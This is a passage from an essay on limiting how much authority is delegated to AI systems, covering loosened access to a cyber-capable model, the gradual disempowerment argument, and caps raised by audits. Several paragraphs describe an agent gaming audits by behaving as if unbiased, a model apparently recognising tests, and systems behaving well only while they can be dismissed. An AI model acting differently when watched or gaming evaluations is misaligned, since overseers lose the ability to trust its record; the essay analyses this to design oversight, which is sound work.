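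Caps on AI can loosen within weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use its most capable hacking model because general release was too risky. Two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on open sale. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, but it had replaced a limit on who may use the capability, which is easier to check, with limits on what the models will do. OpenAI itself found that the new models were worse at resisting attempts to get around their refusals. Requiring, for example, outside approval and a waiting period before a cap is raised would slow this kind of drift without making caps permanent.

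### Many small delegations

People could lose control of their economies, cultures and states even if every cap on delegation held. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that these systems have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, attention and cooperation. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to give them something in return. As AI systems take over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others. Firms that need few workers may have more money to spend on influencing politics, and a government that depends less on workers' taxes has less reason to stop them.

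A rule that limits how many decisions organisations may delegate to AI systems each year does not limit the total they delegate over time. Suppose organisations each year hand over 5% of the decisions that people still make, and each considers this a cautious limit. After 14 years people make slightly less than half of the original decisions, and after 20 years about 36%.

Nobody has directly tested Kulveit and co-authors' argument about the future. The nearest historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Many political scientists have found these states to be less democratic, although others dispute that oil is the cause. Owners may also keep real influence over systems that do all the work, as shareholders do over companies. But even if parts of the argument are wrong, it would be worrying enough if people kept the vote but lost most of their bargaining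 power with their governments.

A cap on the total would be the natural answer, but it would be harder to set than the charity's cap on combined spending in the two towns, because the charity controlled both funds and no single organisation controls how much a society delegates. A government could set limits within its own work, such as requiring that people command its soldiers and decide its court cases. It would have more trouble limiting delegation across the whole economy, and it might have less reason to try once it relied on AI itself.

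### Caps that rise on evidence

Most practical proposals combine a cap with some way of raising it. The charity that knew only that its agent tended to overspend could start with the safe cap of 0.5. If an audit then established that the true bias was 0.1, the charity could raise the cap to 0.9 and reduce its loss from 0.046 to 0.0087. If the true bias were 0.5, the cap would stay at 0.5. Audits therefore help most when the agent turns out to have little bias, which gives developers of good systems a reason to want thorough ones.

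The audit also gives a badly biased agent a reason to look good. An agent with a bias of 0.4 that behaved as if its bias were 0.1 would get the same cap of 0.9, and the average loss would be about 0.102, worse than if the charity had never delegated. This is why it matters that GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of recognising tests. Test results are weaker grounds for raising its cap than records of ordinary work that the model had no reason to think anyone would examine.

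A cap should be able to fall as well as rise. Han recommends renewing an agent's authority whenever the model, the way its parts work together or the surviving evidence changes materially. Otherwise a bank might let a new model keep a limit based on its predecessor's performance.

This combination remains a distinct position only under certain conditions. If evidence can always raise the cap further, it is proportional oversight carried out in steps. If the audits become a formality that every system passes, there is no real limit of either kind. If nobody can supply the evidence, it becomes a fixed cap. This happens when a supplier replaces its model every two months and a proper audit takes three, or when nobody can agree on what would count as proof. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence might become permanent in this way, because scientists may never broadly agree that building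 it would be safe.

The stakes also determine how closely the limit in a mixed rule can follow the evidence. An agent that sends small refunds can produce thousands of results in a month, and the firm can reverse the bad ones, so its limit can follow the evidence closely. Permanent control of a country's armed forces is at the other extreme. A government could test an AI system in exercises and let it command for a year, but that year would show only how the system behaves while people can still dismiss it.
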